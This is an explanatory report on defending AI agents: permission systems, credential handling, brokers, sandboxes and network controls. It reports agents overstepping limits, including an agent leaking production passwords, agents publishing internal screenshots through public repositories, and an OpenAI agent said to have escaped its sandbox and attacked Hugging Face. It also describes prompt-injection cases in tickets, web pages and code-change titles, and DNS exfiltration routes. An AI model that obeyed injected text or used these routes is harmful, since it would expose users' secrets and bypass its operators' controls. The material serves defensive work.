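An overlapping team's measurements of five other defences are less encouraging. Sharma and colleagues used Ajar to test them on the same AgentDojo tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 making or preparing the decisions. Their results, rounded, were:

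| Defence | How it decides | Weighted excess left open | Legitimate calls refused | Fall in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model predicts what the user would allow | 8% | 9% | 11 |
| CaMeL | Rules follow where each piece of data came from | 9% | 41% | 22 |
| Progent | A model writes limits for the task and updates them | 10% | 23% | 0 |
| AC4A | A model writes limits once per task | 11% | 31% | 35 |
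| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30% | 1–3% | 3 |

The first four leave similar amounts of excess access open, too close to rank. They differ far more in how much they interfere with the agent's work. Agents using Progent finished as many tasks as an undefended agent, while those using AC4A finished over a third fewer. Auto mode rarely interferes, but it leaves almost as much open as a plain list of the right tools does. The comparison is slightly unfair to Progent, which left only 3% open when the researchers counted every point at which it could tighten its limits. The researchers also scored Auto mode on fewer calls, which makes its comparison uneven. A company choosing a defence should ask how much excess access it leaves open and how much legitimate work it blocks, since a vendor can improve either figure by making the other worse.

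### Permissions that run out

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a different way to handle an agent's changing needs. The agent starts with a small baseline of access. It can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets, and pays for what it holds from a budget that slowly refills. It sees the prices in advance, so it can choose a cheaper tool or return access early.

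Read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3 and administrator permission 9. The cost per minute is the sum of these weights, each raised if the agent has made many recent requests, multiplied by a factor for how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. That factor is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the combination already present. One such combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three, the factor is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system always refuses the third. It also keeps a record of what the agent has read, so an agent that has read sensitive data can't regain permission to send data out by giving up its access to that data.

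The proposal includes a simulated example with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. An agent fixing a failed software build first borrows permission to read the code, then permission to write, and returns both when finished. It uses 93 units and holds write access for six minutes. If it had taken both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units.

Later in the simulation, an injected instruction leads the agent to collect private code. It borrows access to eight repositories, and the price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. When its budget can't cover the ninth, its owner receives one request covering 22 repositories, which is much easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight. The ban on the forbidden combination, not the budget, stops it from publishing the code.

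The budget does limit how much an agent can spend. In one hour, an agent with a full budget can spend at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units unless its owner approves more, enough to hold 15 read permissions for the hour at the lowest price. But an attacker can copy a private file in seconds, so limiting how long an agent holds access may not limit the harm much. The simulation shows how the system is meant to work but isn't evidence that it does, since its authors chose all the numbers.

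Banning the combination would also cause problems for the invented support agent, which has all three properties whenever it reads a stranger's ticket, looks up private records and sends a reply. The shop would need an exception for every ticket, and the ban would soon stop restricting the agent. Limiting the agent to the record of the person it is answering would work better.

An overlapping team has separately tested whether agents respond to visible prices. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 544 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three ordinary tools do this through the normal personnel process, and three more powerful ones do it in other ways, such as writing directly to the database. All six work, but each ordinary tool returns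 a temporary error the first time the agent calls it.

The team compared agents that saw no extra information, agents that saw a label with each tool's level of access and a cost from 1 to 10, agents with an instruction to use the least access necessary, and agents with both. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, gained the most from having both:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without a powerful tool |
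|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agent tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then chose a powerful one, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. Labels of the same length that showed response times didn't help any of the models, so the benefit came from the information about access. Even under the condition that worked best for each model, five of the eight finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a powerful tool.

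Labels take little effort to add and are worth having, but these results support Parkinson and colleagues in treating them as an addition to hard limits. The results also suggest a simpler improvement: a company could program each tool to retry after a temporary error, so the model would see fewer failures to work around. Without errors, the two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios.

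### When the task is unclear or hostile

A permission computed from a task can only be as good as the task's description. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that people often leave tasks underspecified and expect the agent to fill in the details. One AgentDojo task asks an agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack without naming them. A classifier has to guess, so it grants too much access or too little. PAuth asks the user instead, which is safer, but users will be interrupted often if 29% of tasks raise a question.

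A hostile description is worse, because the system may work exactly as designed and still grant the attacker's request. Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too much if someone has tampered with the description. All 600 tasks in the experiment were legitimate, so the 84.4% doesn't show how the system would perform under attack. PAuth's 634 hostile calls all departed from an honest task, so that experiment didn't test tasks written by an attacker either. PAuth's design also assumes that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it.

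In the invented shop, strangers write all the tasks. If a classifier set permissions by reading the tickets, a customer could write that they also needed help with a neighbour's order, and the classifier might grant access to both. The shop can avoid this by setting permissions from the customer's login and a menu on the ticket form, rather than from the free text. The login determines whose orders the agent may read, and the menu, with options such as "late" or "damaged", determines which tools it gets. A customer can falsely choose "damaged", but gains only a refund tool limited to their own orders. The free text can still affect how the agent uses its permissions.

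Permissions may also need to change partway through a task, when the conversation already contains text from strangers, as in the GitLab example. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the conversation before changing permissions is secure but makes the agent forget its earlier work. That matters little for a support agent, and clearing the conversation between tickets also keeps one customer's data out of the next customer's reply.

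Permissions that are each correct can together let an agent do something nobody approved. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data to infer a relationship that no single source reveals. They found no settled way to prevent this. Giving an agent fewer sources per task helps, but it also makes the agent less useful.

### When to ask a person

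Many platforms ask a person to approve an agent's actions. Surapani and colleagues would reserve this for high-risk actions, such as external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software releases. They would rely on narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reading, and have the service check actions of intermediate risk. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. It judges, without measuring, that human approval provides high security but leaves the agent little autonomy and causes long delays.

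Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite this as a sign that users tend to approve requests to get on with their work. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic also published it in an article about Auto mode, which replaces many of the prompts, so the company had a reason to present the prompts as ineffective. To find out whether people approve by habit, researchers would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and measure how often users approved them.

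Users could still get into the habit of approving tool calls without checking them. In PAuth's benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A user who approved each call would have to check intermediate numbers they had never asked about. Sharma and colleagues expect people in this position to turn on automatic approval, which leaves them with no check.

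Fewer and better prompts would help. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a prompt show the action, its arguments, the data involved and the sources that influenced it, and let the user accept, narrow or refuse the request. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from facts recorded by the system. An agent's own account may mislead, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls what it writes.

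For routine actions, a fixed limit may work better than approval. Suppose the invented shop receives 80 refund requests a day. If the support manager has to approve them all, she or he will probably stop reading them closely. The payment service could instead approve a refund automatically if it is under $50, no more than the price paid, the only refund for that order and returned to the original card. If four requests a day fall outside these limits, the manager has time to read them. The service applies the same limits to every request, no matter how many came before it, and injected text can't override them.

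The shop can't use fixed limits to check whether the kettle was really cracked, but a tired manager with 80 requests couldn't check either. The shop still needs a limit on the day's total, like the spending limits discussed below.

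## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A thief who copies the invented shop's payment key can ignore any limits on the agent that the payment service doesn't enforce. The surest protection is to keep the key where the agent can't read it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) reports that the usual practice is still to give the key directly to the agent's process, for example in a file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts).

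In the invented shop, the tool's code attaches the key, so the model doesn't normally see it. But if the shop added a tool that reads files or runs commands under the same account, the model could open the file with the key and include the key in a reply.

### From issue to expiry

The table shows the stages in the life of the shop's payment key. Committing a file means saving it in a project's version history, which other people may be able to read.

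| Stage | What happens to the key | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The payment service creates it and shows it to a developer | The developer pastes it into a chat or an email |
| Storage | The developer saves it in a file on the server | Someone commits the file, or malware reads it |
| Delivery | The server passes it to the agent's process | Other programs that the agent starts receive a copy |
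| Use | The refund tool sends it to the payment service | It appears in a log, a screenshot or the model's context |
| Rotation | The developer replaces it with a new key | Nobody revokes the old key, so earlier copies still work |
| Expiry | It stops working on a set date | Many API keys have no such date |

Some leaks at the storage stage happen because developers follow popular setup guides, which often recommend putting API keys directly into configuration files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, but readers can check the setup guides themselves.

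Credentials in a file that never leaves the developer's computer are also at risk. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool, that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. They used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets. In a 2026 case, attackers wrote instructions into the title of a proposed code change. Several coding agents that read the title then leaked secrets, which they could access because the secrets were in their environment from the start.

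During use, credentials most often leak through an ordinary debugging habit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. They sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace, filtered them by keyword and code analysis, and ran the 3,156 most suspicious with fake credentials. They found that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Nearly half the sample contained no credential-related keywords, and about 6% of the rest leaked credentials.

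Attackers had written 83 of these skills, and careless developers had written the other 437. Of the 1,371 flaws in the careless developers' skills, 73.5% came from code that printed sensitive values, usually for debugging. One skill printed the tokens for a user's Google Workspace account. In an ordinary program, that text goes to the developer's screen or a log file. An agent platform also adds it to the model's context, so someone who can chat with the agent may be able to get the tokens by asking for them. Developers should remove such print statements, and platforms could delete known credentials from a tool's output before the model receives it.

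Rotation fails when people delete a leaked key but don't revoke it. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed keys from 107 repositories, but the keys remained in more than 50 copies of those repositories that other people had made. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets that were valid in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026, so a thief who found one could have used it for about four years. The right order is to revoke the leaked key before cleaning up the files.

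### Approvals that save passwords

A Claude Code user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again" when approving a command. The agent then saves the exact command, including any database password in it, as a rule in a settings file in the project folder.

The security company Apiiro searched for these files on GitHub and published its results in early November 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that 1,122 of 104,185 public copies (about 1.1%) contained a secret. The risk grows as approvals accumulate. One in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro also searched version histories, shared settings files and saved conversations, which raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

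IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) adds that Apiiro didn't try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. The 1.1% also describes only public files, so it is weak evidence of how likely a given user's file is to become public. Malware can still easily read a private file.

To keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the version-control program, ignores on that computer. The list isn't copied to other computers with the project, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. In 539 of the affected repositories, Claude helped write a commit that changed the file. Of the 16 coding agents that Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved full commands in a project file by default. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the team was considering ways to catch secrets but gave no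 date.

TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports a higher rate. The security company Lakera found 428 copies of the same settings file in published software packages, and 33 of them (7.7%) contained live credentials. The two figures come from different groups of users, so neither is the rate for all users of the tool.

Software that scans for secrets can miss saved passwords. Two common scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, or 19%. Scanners look for the typical format of an API key, but a password typed into a command can look like any other word. Cornelißen recommends storing the password in an environment variable, so the saved rule contains only the variable's name. Another option is to approve a pattern of commands instead of the exact command. This keeps the password out of the file but also approves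 commands the user has never seen, so it suits only harmless ones.

It is less clear whether AI makes developers more careless with credentials. SecurityBrief reports GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%, but people who use Claude Code may work on newer projects that need more keys. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 72% of cases where a developer had written a credential into a skill's code, but that means little unless we know how many of the other skills also had AI assistance.

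### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can expose credentials while trying to do its job. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports one such case, in which a coding agent couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files when it needed only particular settings, and it leaked live production passwords and tokens for an HR system.

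The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than a log, since a model can give a convincing but false account of its own actions. The article also carries a tag for NordLayer AI Scout, a product from a security vendor that benefits if readers worry about such agents. But the mechanism is plausible, because a warning given in one session may have no effect on the next, which starts without it. Using a tool that returned only one named setting, or keeping production passwords off the machine where the agent worked, would have prevented this leak more reliably than a warning.

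Images can leak too. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes how coding agents published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the number of organisations at 343. Glow, which sells security for AI on employees' computers, began notifying the organisations on September 9, 2026, and published its findings on September 29.

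Developers had asked agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to a proposed change. GitHub lets people do this in a web browser, but the agents worked through a command line that couldn't, so they put the images in a public repository and linked to them from the private one. Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. At one software company, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings.

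Most of Glow's examples are unreleased features and customer records, but it also reports exposed secrets and live administrator access. Scanners that read only text miss a key in a screenshot. In 93% of cases, the images were in an employee's personal GitHub account, where a company checking its own repositories would not have found them. The agents needed permission to create public repositories, a permission few code reviews require. If their credentials had lacked it, the upload would have failed and the developer could have attached the images by hand.

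A platform's maker can also collect secrets without the user noticing. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes a test in which a researcher put a fake API key and a fake database password in a settings file. Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploaded the whole repository to cloud storage, and both appeared unaltered in the network traffic. Sonar sells code-checking software, but the test is easy to repeat, and a planted secret would not otherwise appear in the traffic.

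### When one company holds everyone's keys

The creator of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had AI write its code. In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a key that let anyone who had it read Moltbook's misconfigured database. The identity vendor Curity reports that the database exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys. About 17,000 people owned the agents, so the average owner had almost 90 API keys at risk. Moltbook fixed the flaw quickly, but its users could not have prevented the exposure, however carefully they stored their own copies of the keys.

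The theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot in August 2025 did more damage. The chatbot answered visitors on companies' websites and passed their details to Salesforce, where the companies kept customer records. Each company had approved this connection through OAuth, and Salesloft held the resulting tokens, so the thieves didn't have to break into any of the companies. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers stole data from August 8 to 18 and searched it for more credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

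OAuth made that response easier because two companies could cancel access for hundreds of others without anyone changing a password. It didn't limit the damage during the previous 12 days. A company that connects an agent through such a service should grant it access only to the records it needs and should keep passwords out of customer records.

Services that route requests to AI models are a similar target. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, which stores companies' keys for many AI providers. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, gives an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities and uses the theft to argue for credential brokers. But a broker also collects many credentials in one place, so the argument holds only if the broker is much harder to break into than LiteLLM was.

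### Four ways to deliver a credential

A plaintext file is the quickest way to give an agent a key, because the developer types the key in once and any program can read the file. A vault is a separate service that encrypts stored keys, checks the identity of each requester and records each request. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault accepts the SPIFFE identities described earlier. An agent with such an identity can therefore log in to the vault without another stored password. But once the agent has retrieved a key, it can leak that key as easily as one read from a file.

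A short-lived token limits how long a stolen copy is useful. A credential broker can offer more protection by holding the real key and making calls on the agent's behalf, so the agent gets only the results.

| Method | What the agent receives | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext file | The key | Use it from anywhere until someone revokes it |
| Vault that the agent reads | The key, after an identity check | The same, though the vault's records may help an investigation |
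| Short-lived token | A token for one service, ideally with a narrow scope | Use it until it expires, unless the service ties it to the agent |
| Broker that makes the call | Permission to request certain actions | Nothing, if the broker accepts requests only from the agent's own connection |

Some brokers issue tokens instead of making calls. Hartman proposes splitting this kind of broker into one part that decides whether to approve requests but can't read credentials, and another that issues credentials but can't approve requests. An attacker would have to compromise both parts to issue tokens at will.

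Hartman gives the example of an agent that reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket and notifies a colleague. If the agent stores a key for each step, a thief who takes it over gets all four, whereas with the broker the thief gets one token that only allows reading the performance data and expires after 60 seconds. But an attacker who keeps control of the agent can request the other three tokens as each step comes up, and the broker will issue them if the requests look normal.

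### How much a short life helps

A thief who copies a credential as soon as it is issued can use a 90-day key for up to 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. The ratio is the same if the theft happens at a random moment, because the thief then has on average half the lifetime left, which is 45 days for the key and seven and a half minutes for the token.

Short-lived credentials help most against leaks that someone finds later. If the commands in Apiiro's files had contained 15-minute tokens, almost all of those tokens would have expired before anyone searched GitHub for them. The same is true of tokens in old logs, screenshots and copied repositories.

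They do much less against a thief who is ready to act. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test by the security company Adversa AI. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, was running without approval prompts when it read a web page with hidden instructions, and 28 seconds later the contents of a file of production secrets reached the researchers' server. One model followed the instructions in half of the attempts, and two others refused. GitHub declined to treat the result as a vulnerability.

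In the invented shop's case, a token with a narrow scope would protect customer data far better than one with a short lifetime. Suppose a thief stole a 15-minute token for the whole customer database 28 seconds after it was issued. Unless the database limited the rate, a script could copy all 200,000 records in the remaining 872 seconds, at about 230 a second. A token for one customer's orders would expose only those orders, even if it lasted all day.

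A short lifetime also fails if the thief can get another credential. The thief may have stolen a refresh token, which many OAuth services issue so that programs can renew access without asking the user again. Or the stolen token may allow its holder to create a permanent API key that still works after the token expires. The shop should protect whatever issues its tokens at least as well as the tokens themselves, and should never give the support agent permission to create credentials.

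Services can also tie a token to a private key that stays with the agent, so a copy of the token alone is useless. Hartman and Ganesan both do this with an existing standard called DPoP. It would stop a thief who found the token in a log, but not one who controlled the agent and could use its private key without copying it.

### How a broker handles a request

Jin and colleagues built a prototype broker, CapSeal, that runs on the same machine as the agent. If the invented shop used it, a refund would go through these steps:

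1. The agent's software connects to the broker and opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so a program can't simply claim to be the support agent.
2. The software requests permission for one kind of action, such as sending a refund to the payment service.
3. The broker checks the request against the shop's rules. It can refuse, ask a person or return a handle, which is a reference that works only in this session.
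4. The software sends the handle with the order number and the amount. It adds a sequence number, a random value and the time, so that the broker can reject a repeated copy of the request.
5. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that the agent hasn't used up its permitted number of calls, and that the destination and the format of the request match the permission. It then attaches the payment key and makes the call. If the response contains a credential, the broker removes it before passing the response on.
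6. The broker records what happened in a log that reveals later changes.

The destination check in the fifth step is essential. Without it, a broker might attach the payment key to any request and send it to any address the agent supplied, which would let an attacker collect the key at their own address. CapSeal fixes the permitted address in advance. In Ganesan's design, the agent's runtime, not the model, determines which service receives a signed request. This is the same idea behind passkeys, the login keys that replace passwords on many websites, where the browser determines which site a passkey works for instead of leaving that to the user.

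A simpler version may be enough for many companies. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which concerns agents in healthcare, describes a small program that runs beside each agent and holds all the agent's keys. The agent sends an ordinary request to a local address, and the program forwards the request with the right key added. The program also restricts the destination, number and size of requests. The designers built it after an audit found keys in several kinds of files that the agents could read.

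Jin and colleagues assume that CapSeal runs on a machine where the operating system keeps programs apart and no attacker has administrator rights. An attacker with those rights could read the payment key from the broker's memory.

### Agyn's separate containers

Agyn, an open-source platform, implements this separation with containers, which are closed compartments for running programs. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes how the platform starts an agent. When a user sends a message, the platform looks up the agent's secrets, gets the agent a new network identity and starts a group of containers. One container runs the agent process, which communicates with the model. Others run the tool servers, which call outside services.

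The containers have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection. Agyn puts each secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never in the agent's. If the example shop used Agyn, the payment key would be in the refund tool's container. The agent could request a refund through that tool, but it couldn't find the key by searching its own files or environment variables. Someone who took over the refund tool would get the payment key but not the key to the customer database.

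By default, Agyn stops the containers and deletes the agent's network identity after five minutes without activity. It keeps the agent's working files for the next message. Those files could preserve a leaked key if a badly written tool returned the key in an error message and the agent saved that error message to them.

Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials. That is too strong, because it assumes that no tool ever returns a credential, and they report no tests of attacks on the platform. They also chose the seven features used to compare Agyn with four other platforms, and only Agyn has all seven. The design is still sound, and a small company can copy its main idea without adopting the platform. The invented shop could run the refund tool as a separate program under its own account and let only that account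 read the payment key.

### What a broker doesn't prevent

A broker protects the key, but a misled agent can still request a permitted action that does harm. Suppose a customer files a ticket falsely claiming that a kettle arrived broken, and hidden text in the ticket leads the support agent to request a $40 refund without the usual checks. The request goes to the right address, has the right format and is under the limit, so the broker attaches the key. The payment service then issues the refund, and the shop loses $40 even though the key never leaked.

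A broker also wouldn't stop the agent from putting another customer's address in a reply. The broker can hide the database password, but it has to return customer records for the agent to do its job. Ganesan accepts this limit for the Agent Authenticator. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can still misuse any service the agent has permission to use.

Ganesan proposes restricting that permission and having a person approve high-risk actions on their own device. Each approval covers one exact action, so an attacker can't reuse it for another. The idea is reasonable, but Ganesan hasn't fully built the system, and people may approve its requests as automatically as they approve others.

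A broker is also a convenient place to enforce limits, because every call that uses its keys has to pass through it. The invented shop receives about 80 refund requests a day. If its broker allowed at most 100 refunds a day, of up to $50 each, a misled agent could cost the shop no more than $5,000 a day, but the broker could not distinguish genuine refunds from improper ones.

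## Isolating the agent's code and checking what it loads

Some agents write and run their own code, which can use anything it can reach even if a broker protects the main credentials. Suppose the invented shop starts selling to cafés, which report damaged deliveries by attaching a spreadsheet to a ticket. The support agent writes and runs a short Python program to add up the losses. The spreadsheets come from outsiders, so hidden text in one could lead the agent to write a program that searches the server for passwords instead.

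### What a sandbox has to separate

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and services running code can reach. For the spreadsheet program, it should cover five things:

- Files: the program has to read one spreadsheet and write one result, so it shouldn't see saved tickets, settings or keys.
- Processes: it shouldn't be able to inspect or stop other programs, such as the refund tool. A cap on memory and processor time also keeps an endless loop from slowing down the server.
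- Network: adding up numbers requires no connection at all.
- Other agents: each ticket should get a new sandbox, so that code from one café can't leave anything behind for the next. Dialogflow's chatbots lacked this separation because they shared a runtime.
- Cloud credentials: cloud platforms often give code an execution role, whose permissions are available to anything running in that environment. The spreadsheet program doesn't need one.

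A sandbox restricts only the parts of the agent that run inside it. According to Anthropic, the sandbox built into Claude Code restricts the commands the agent runs but not its file tools or tool servers, which run directly on the user's machine. Turning it on therefore does not protect a user from a malicious tool server. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine isolates the file tools and tool servers too.

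The program that enforces an agent's limits should be separate from the one that reads untrusted text. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined enforced their file rules at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so an attacker who took over the input processing could probably bypass the rules too.

Removing secrets from the environment is easy and works well. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, an agent ran commands in an environment that contained secrets and leaked them in all ten runs. In ten more runs with the secrets removed, it leaked none and still completed every task. The experiment used one model and one invented scenario, but the result is unsurprising because the environment no longer contained any secrets to leak.

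### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Programs use it through requests known as system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the kernel of the host, the machine the sandbox runs on.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a substitute kernel that handles most system calls itself. Firecracker, from Amazon, runs code in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few simulated devices.

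*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products. The table shows its results for one product of each kind, except that escape flaws, which let code affect the host, are listed for the underlying software.

| | Container (Daytona) | gVisor | Firecracker (E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host's kernel | The kernel's own features | A substitute kernel | A separate kernel in a virtual machine |
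| Published escape flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Host details the code could read, out of 28 tested | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The counts of escape flaws are too small to rank gVisor against Firecracker. No published attack uses either Firecracker flaw to take over the host completely, and a low count can also mean that few people have looked. The better argument against containers is the Linux kernel's roughly 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. Code in a container can try to exploit any of these that an ordinary program can trigger. Code in a microVM can mostly reach only its own kernel, and gVisor passes few system calls to the host.

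A product's settings can weaken a strong design. Daytona ran its containers in a privileged mode that turned off several of the kernel's usual protections. Arrakis, another microVM product, let code inside the sandbox use the host's hardware support for virtual machines, which gives an attacker more to target. Updates also matter, and the default Firecracker version in self-hosted E2B hadn't changed for 399 days.

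Stronger isolation usually requires more memory and a slower start. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents. DeepSeek chooses the sandbox type by task, using containers for most software work, Firecracker where isolation matters more, and full virtual machines only for tasks that need a complete operating system. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that gVisor can cause problems for build tools that depend on unusual system calls.

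gVisor or a microVM is the better choice for the invented shop because strangers can influence the code. A container would probably be enough if the shop's developer wrote the adding-up program once and the agent could only supply the spreadsheet.

### Limiting where code can connect

The safest network rule is default deny, which blocks every connection the owner hasn't listed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies it to agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. The agent can connect only to the model, a gateway for its tools, and DNS, which looks up the numeric address for a name such as example.com. Sandboxes that run the agent's code usually get no outside access. Separate tool servers hold the credentials, so the agent can change other systems only through those servers.

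Some code needs outside access, for example to install a package of ready-made code. An allowlist names the permitted destinations, but a list of numeric addresses is too crude. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that at this level, installing a package and sending data to an attacker both look like an encrypted connection to some address. It therefore sends all outside traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests and, in this case, checks the full web address and content of each one.

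*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a working proxy of this kind for training agents. Its rules can allow downloads from one part of a site and block everything else there. When it refuses a request, it immediately returns the reason, so the agent's tools don't hang. In audit mode, it records what it would have blocked but lets the traffic through. The invented shop could run such a proxy in audit mode for a week, allow any legitimate destinations it had forgotten, and then start blocking.

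Data can still leak through an allowed destination. Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the name of the site but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data leave, because anyone can store files there. Removing the agent's own GitHub login doesn't fully solve this, since injected text could give the agent the attacker's login. A proxy that inspects traffic can block uploads, but it has to decrypt the agent's connections, which makes the proxy a valuable target.

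Unwanted data can also get into the agent's environment. In some of the programming tasks used to train Avalon-M1, a public package service offered later versions of the code the agent was supposed to fix, so an agent with access to that service could have downloaded the answer.

DNS is easy to overlook because almost every program needs it. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs code in Firecracker microVMs. AWS had advertised the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as having no external access. BeyondTrust (2026), which sells software for controlling privileged access, found that code in this mode could still make public DNS lookups. A domain's owner can see the lookups for it, so an attacker could receive data through lookups for a domain they own.

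BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, explaining that the sandbox needed DNS to reach Amazon's S3 storage. AWS closed the route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. A company that allows DNS should therefore restrict which names its agents can look up.

The proxy can have its own flaws. According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI agent that broke out of its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had found a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy.

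### The AgentCore flaws

Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, also found two ways to run unauthorised commands inside AgentCore's Code Interpreter. Both came from AgentCore's software development kit (SDK) for Python, a set of functions that developers use in their own programs. One function, install_packages(), took the name of a package, checked it and put it into a command for the sandbox to run. The check was too weak, so a specially written name could add another command.

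AWS fixed this, but Garcia found a way around the fix, so AWS had to fix it again. The table draws on two AWS bulletins, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). The release dates come from Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026), and the scores come from Mascellino's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (2026).

| | CVE-2026-12530 | CVE-2026-16796 |
|---|---|---|
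| Weakness | An incomplete list of forbidden characters | A stricter rule that still let some commands through |
| Affected versions | 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | All before 1.18.1 |
| Fixed in | 1.6.1, April 2026 | 1.18.1, July 2026 |
| AWS bulletin | June 17, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| Severity, CVSS 3.1 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Severity, CVSS 4.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Version 1.18.1 tightened the check again. More importantly, the SDK now marks each package name as plain text, so the sandbox no longer interprets any part of it as a command. The standard defence against SQL injection uses the same idea, which is more reliable than trying to list every dangerous name.

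An attacker could get AWS credentials only if three conditions held:

1. Text that the attacker could influence reached install_packages(). It might come from a user, from a document the agent read, or from a list of packages in somebody else's code.
2. The customer used a vulnerable version of the SDK.
3. The customer had set up a custom Code Interpreter with an execution role attached.

Mascellino reports that BeyondTrust found the fault in the SDK function, not in the sandbox. Firecracker's isolation held throughout, but the attacker didn't have to break out because the role's temporary credentials were available inside the sandbox. With those credentials, the attacker could do whatever the role allowed in the customer's other AWS services. In the logs, this could look like the application's normal activity.

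AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside the virtual machine can obtain these credentials, whatever the machine's network mode. The possible damage therefore depended mainly on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could read every file in the account's S3 storage and every secret in its password store, so a developer who used that role could have exposed far more than the agent needed.

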